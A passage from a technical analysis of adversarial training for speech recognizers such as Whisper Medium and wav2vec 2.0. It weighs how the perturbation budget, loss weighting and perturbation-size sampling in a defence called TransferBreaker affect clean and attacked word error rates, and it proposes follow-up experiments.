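$$L + \lambda_1\,(L + \varepsilon P) = (1+\lambda_1)\Big[L + \frac{\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_1}\,\varepsilon P\Big].$$

The factor in front of P sets how strongly training favours robustness over accuracy on clean speech. Raising λ₁ from 2 to 6 increases this factor by 29%, from 0.67ε to 0.86ε, and that change alone added 1.7 points to Whisper Medium's clean WER and 1.3 points to wav2vec 2.0's. Moving the training budget from 27 to 22 dB increases the factor by 78%, so the extra 5 dB may account for part of TransferBreaker's loss of accuracy on clean speech. Its clean WER rises from 16.4% to 18.9%, which only partly meets the condition that clean performance be preserved.

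No matched-budget comparison settles how large the training budget should be. Nafez and colleagues varied the loss weights, the mixture of gradients, its schedule and the number of perturbations per recording, but not the training SNR. Their tests between 17 and 37 dB varied only the attack's SNR, and all the TransferBreaker models in those tests were trained at 22 dB.

The missing comparison also affects the case against standard adversarial training, which also ran at 22 dB. If that method loses accuracy because it must resist too many perturbations, a larger budget should hurt it more than it hurts TransferBreaker. With the smaller budget of 27 dB, standard training might do better on clean speech and perhaps under attack. This probably wouldn't close the 15-point gap under attacks from the public model, but it might close the 1.4-point gap on clean speech.

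Joshi and colleagues drew the size ε of each perturbation at random between 0.0001 and 0.02, on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range was equally likely. Half of the draws were below 0.0014, and only 13% were above the test cap of 0.01. On the example clip, about 70% of the draws would be quieter than the 22 dB cap of 0.004. Drawing ε this way adds no gradient passes and may help explain why their clean WER barely changed, although their recognizer and data also differ from those in the later study.

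Training on a mix of perturbation sizes did not protect the recognizer against perturbations larger than those in training. At ε = 0.1, five times the largest training cap, the 500-step attack brought the fine-tuned recognizer's output to a WER of 10.0% against the attacker's sentence, compared with 16.5% for the undefended recognizer. A lower WER here means a more successful attack. Żelasko and colleagues warned in 2021 that adversarial training can fail against threat models it did not include. The omission was reasonable here, and the failure matters less, because on the example clip a flat perturbation of that size is 6 dB louder than the speech.

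A developer could test the training budget directly with a modest amount of compute. A full TransferBreaker run takes about 7 hours on wav2vec 2.0 Large and 21 hours on Whisper Medium. Training at 22, 27 and 32 dB with three random seeds each would take 65 hours on wav2vec 2.0 Large, and the same nine runs with standard adversarial fine-tuning would add 36 hours. Repeating each run with different seeds is worthwhile because Nafez and colleagues left out error bars, as repeating the training across four large recognizers required too much compute. Another set of runs at 27 dB with 20 search steps would show whether a better search can replace the louder perturbations.

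Until someone runs that comparison, the test budget is the more defensible starting point for training if a developer cares most about clean speech. The developer could also try a looser budget and check the results on held-out recordings. The test budget must also match the real threat, and even 22 dB may be too strict for audio that an attacker plays in a room.
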